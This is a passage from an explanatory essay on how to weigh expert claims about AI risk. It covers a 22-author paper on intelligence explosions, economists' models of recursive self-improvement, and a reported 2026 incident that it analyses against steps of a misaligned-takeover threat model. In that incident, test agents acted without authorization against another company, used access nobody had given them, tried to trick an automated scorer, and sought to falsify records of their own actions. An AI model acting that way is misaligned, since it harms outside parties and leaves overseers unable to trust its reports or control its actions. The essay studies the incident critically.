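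Bommasani would borrow from the IPCC, whose authors aim for reasoned agreement rather than vote. When they cannot agree, they use the calibrated terms, describe the rival interpretations and publish dissenting comments. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in how governments regulate it, but he thinks the conference's organizers could manage this conflict of interest much as they do when reviewing papers.

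A process like this would show which claims about AI the researchers accept after debating them, so it would be more informative than a survey of first impressions. NeurIPS would be a good place to ask whether training can produce hidden goals, but a worse place to ask whether AI systems could defeat a government, since few attendees have studied that. The IPCC could reach firm conclusions about warming because scientists had already measured it. AI researchers can't reach equally firm conclusions through any process if nobody has made the relevant measurements.

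### What 22 authors say about an intelligence explosion

Some of the measurements now exist for one mechanism, AI speeding up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that governments should urgently prepare for AI that does this rapidly. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

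The mechanism has two parts. AI systems do more and more of the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI, which is like hiring a larger and faster workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which expand it further. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow the process:

- Diminishing returns. Each advance may be harder to find than the last. In three areas of AI research, historical data suggest that this would not be enough to stop an acceleration once AI did all the work. If nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.
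- Shortages of computing power or data. The evidence on computing power is mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Shortages of data would matter less in programming, where systems can test their own work, than in biology.
- Tasks that AI can't do. Economic models suggest that these need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but there are no data on which tasks will remain.
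- Processes that take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence about how much this would matter.

These claims are cautious, and the paper's title is a question. The paper says that present productivity gains are below the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion. Readers who hear only that Hinton, Bengio and senior people at two rival companies have warned of one will probably think the paper's claims are stronger than they are.

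### Measuring the feedback loop

For that last claim, Chan and colleagues cite nine economists who tried to measure the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computer chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

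return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1. The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Past data imply a value of about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about seven points.

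The second number, how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, is the hardest to measure. Given the other two numbers, the gain would have to be at least 15% per point to keep up the pace of progress. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, which means that an improvement that tripled the efficiency of algorithms would make research a little less than twice as productive, rather than the three times needed.

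The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the next table shows what each would imply if the rest of their calculation stayed the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No |
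| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding work rose a hundredfold in six months. If more effort is producing the same progress, the return to research is below 1 and the gain needed to sustain the acceleration is above 15%.

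In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They describe several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become far better at improving algorithms, where it can quickly check its work, without becoming much better at running a business or planning a war. An acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that process needed no computing power at all. A short or narrow acceleration would do much less to bring about a takeover, which requires systems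 that are good at gaining power.

A reader who can follow this calculation learns more from it than from the 22 names, because she can see how the answer depends on how much AI helps researchers, and what new data would change it. But she still has to trust other people for the 9%, which rests mainly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the names still give her some evidence that the argument doesn't.

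The paper and the measurements are also not independent of each other. Chan and colleagues thank two of the economists for comments, and the economists thank Chan. A third economist, Parker Whitfill, helped produce the estimates of diminishing returns that Chan and colleagues rely on. Six of the paper's 22 authors contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the paper cites on loss of control. A reader who counts all three publications as separate confirmations will overestimate the support for the mechanism.

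Experts also sometimes use the same terms differently. According to METR, some people speak of recursive self-improvement whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others require growth that feeds on itself or needs no humans. Two experts who agree that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that programmers use AI. The economist Tom Cunningham has collected many such definitions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, a much stronger condition than years of progress in a few months.

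Watching how fast AI improves won't show whether the loop has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same loop and finds that it can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. This is why Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

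Even if an intelligence explosion were confirmed, a threat model would still need to explain how it could lead to disaster. Chan and colleagues describe three ways: society might have too little time to adapt, people might lose control of AI systems, or a state or company might use its lead to escape all checks on its power. They do not say which is most likely. Similarly, the 25 researchers interviewed about automated AI research mostly worried that it would speed up other threats.

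### Agents that acted without authorization

Misaligned takeover has its own direct evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted without authorization against another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. The agents recognized that their actions were outside their task but went ahead.

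The agents' motive matters most for the takeover argument. Many of them had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so they could trick it into passing them. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not a human.

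| Step of misaligned takeover | What the incident supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | Agents can pursue a plan together for several days | Whether they can outdo the best people in science, strategy or persuasion |
| Systems have unintended goals, and someone deploys them anyway | Training produced agents that pursued a passing score in ways their developers had forbidden | Whether they have lasting goals beyond the task, and whether a company would knowingly release them |
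| The systems seek power over people as a means to their goals | Agents sought access and information that nobody had given them | Whether they would seek control over people |
| They succeed permanently | Very little | Whether people could stop more capable systems that were trying to avoid notice |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | Nothing | Everything |

The evidence is strongest for the second and third steps. Since the incident, it is difficult to maintain that AI systems are tools that would never break rules on a large scale to reach a goal. In Thorstad's terms, the agents showed Goal Pursuit, since they pursued things that would help them succeed, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because nothing they pursued required disempowering humanity.

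Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others, which is stranger than simply trying to score points. This makes it easier to imagine many separate systems cooperating, which is one way a takeover might happen. But one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been applying that training in the wrong setting.

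About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the tests. So the incident is only weak evidence about whether companies deploy systems they know are misaligned.

We can estimate how far the incident should move someone's opinion. Suppose she considers three possibilities for what training tends to produce. She gives a 10% chance to systems that want lasting control, 40% to systems that will break rules to get a good score on the task in front of them, and 50% to systems that mostly stay within their instructions. She thinks an incident like this had a 50% chance of happening by now if either of the first two is true, and a 5% chance if the third is.

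| What training tends to produce | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that want lasting control | 10% | 18% |
| Systems that break rules for a good score | 40% | 73% |
| Systems that mostly follow instructions | 50% | 9% |

She should now consider the first possibility almost twice as likely as before. But the second is still four times as likely as the first, because the incident is equally good evidence for both. Observations, like testimony, can fail to distinguish between mechanisms. To separate the first two possibilities, she would need a case in which a system gave up a good score to keep some form of control, or passed up an easy chance to gain control because it wouldn't improve the score.

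Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They did not study whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents involved would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Because there were so many records, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

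A layperson can't inspect the records, so she has to take the investigators' word for what happened. But they examined the events they describe, so believing them takes much less trust than believing a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such experiments could show where the unintended goals came from and how far they extend. Experts who dispute this part of the takeover argument have so far had to guess.
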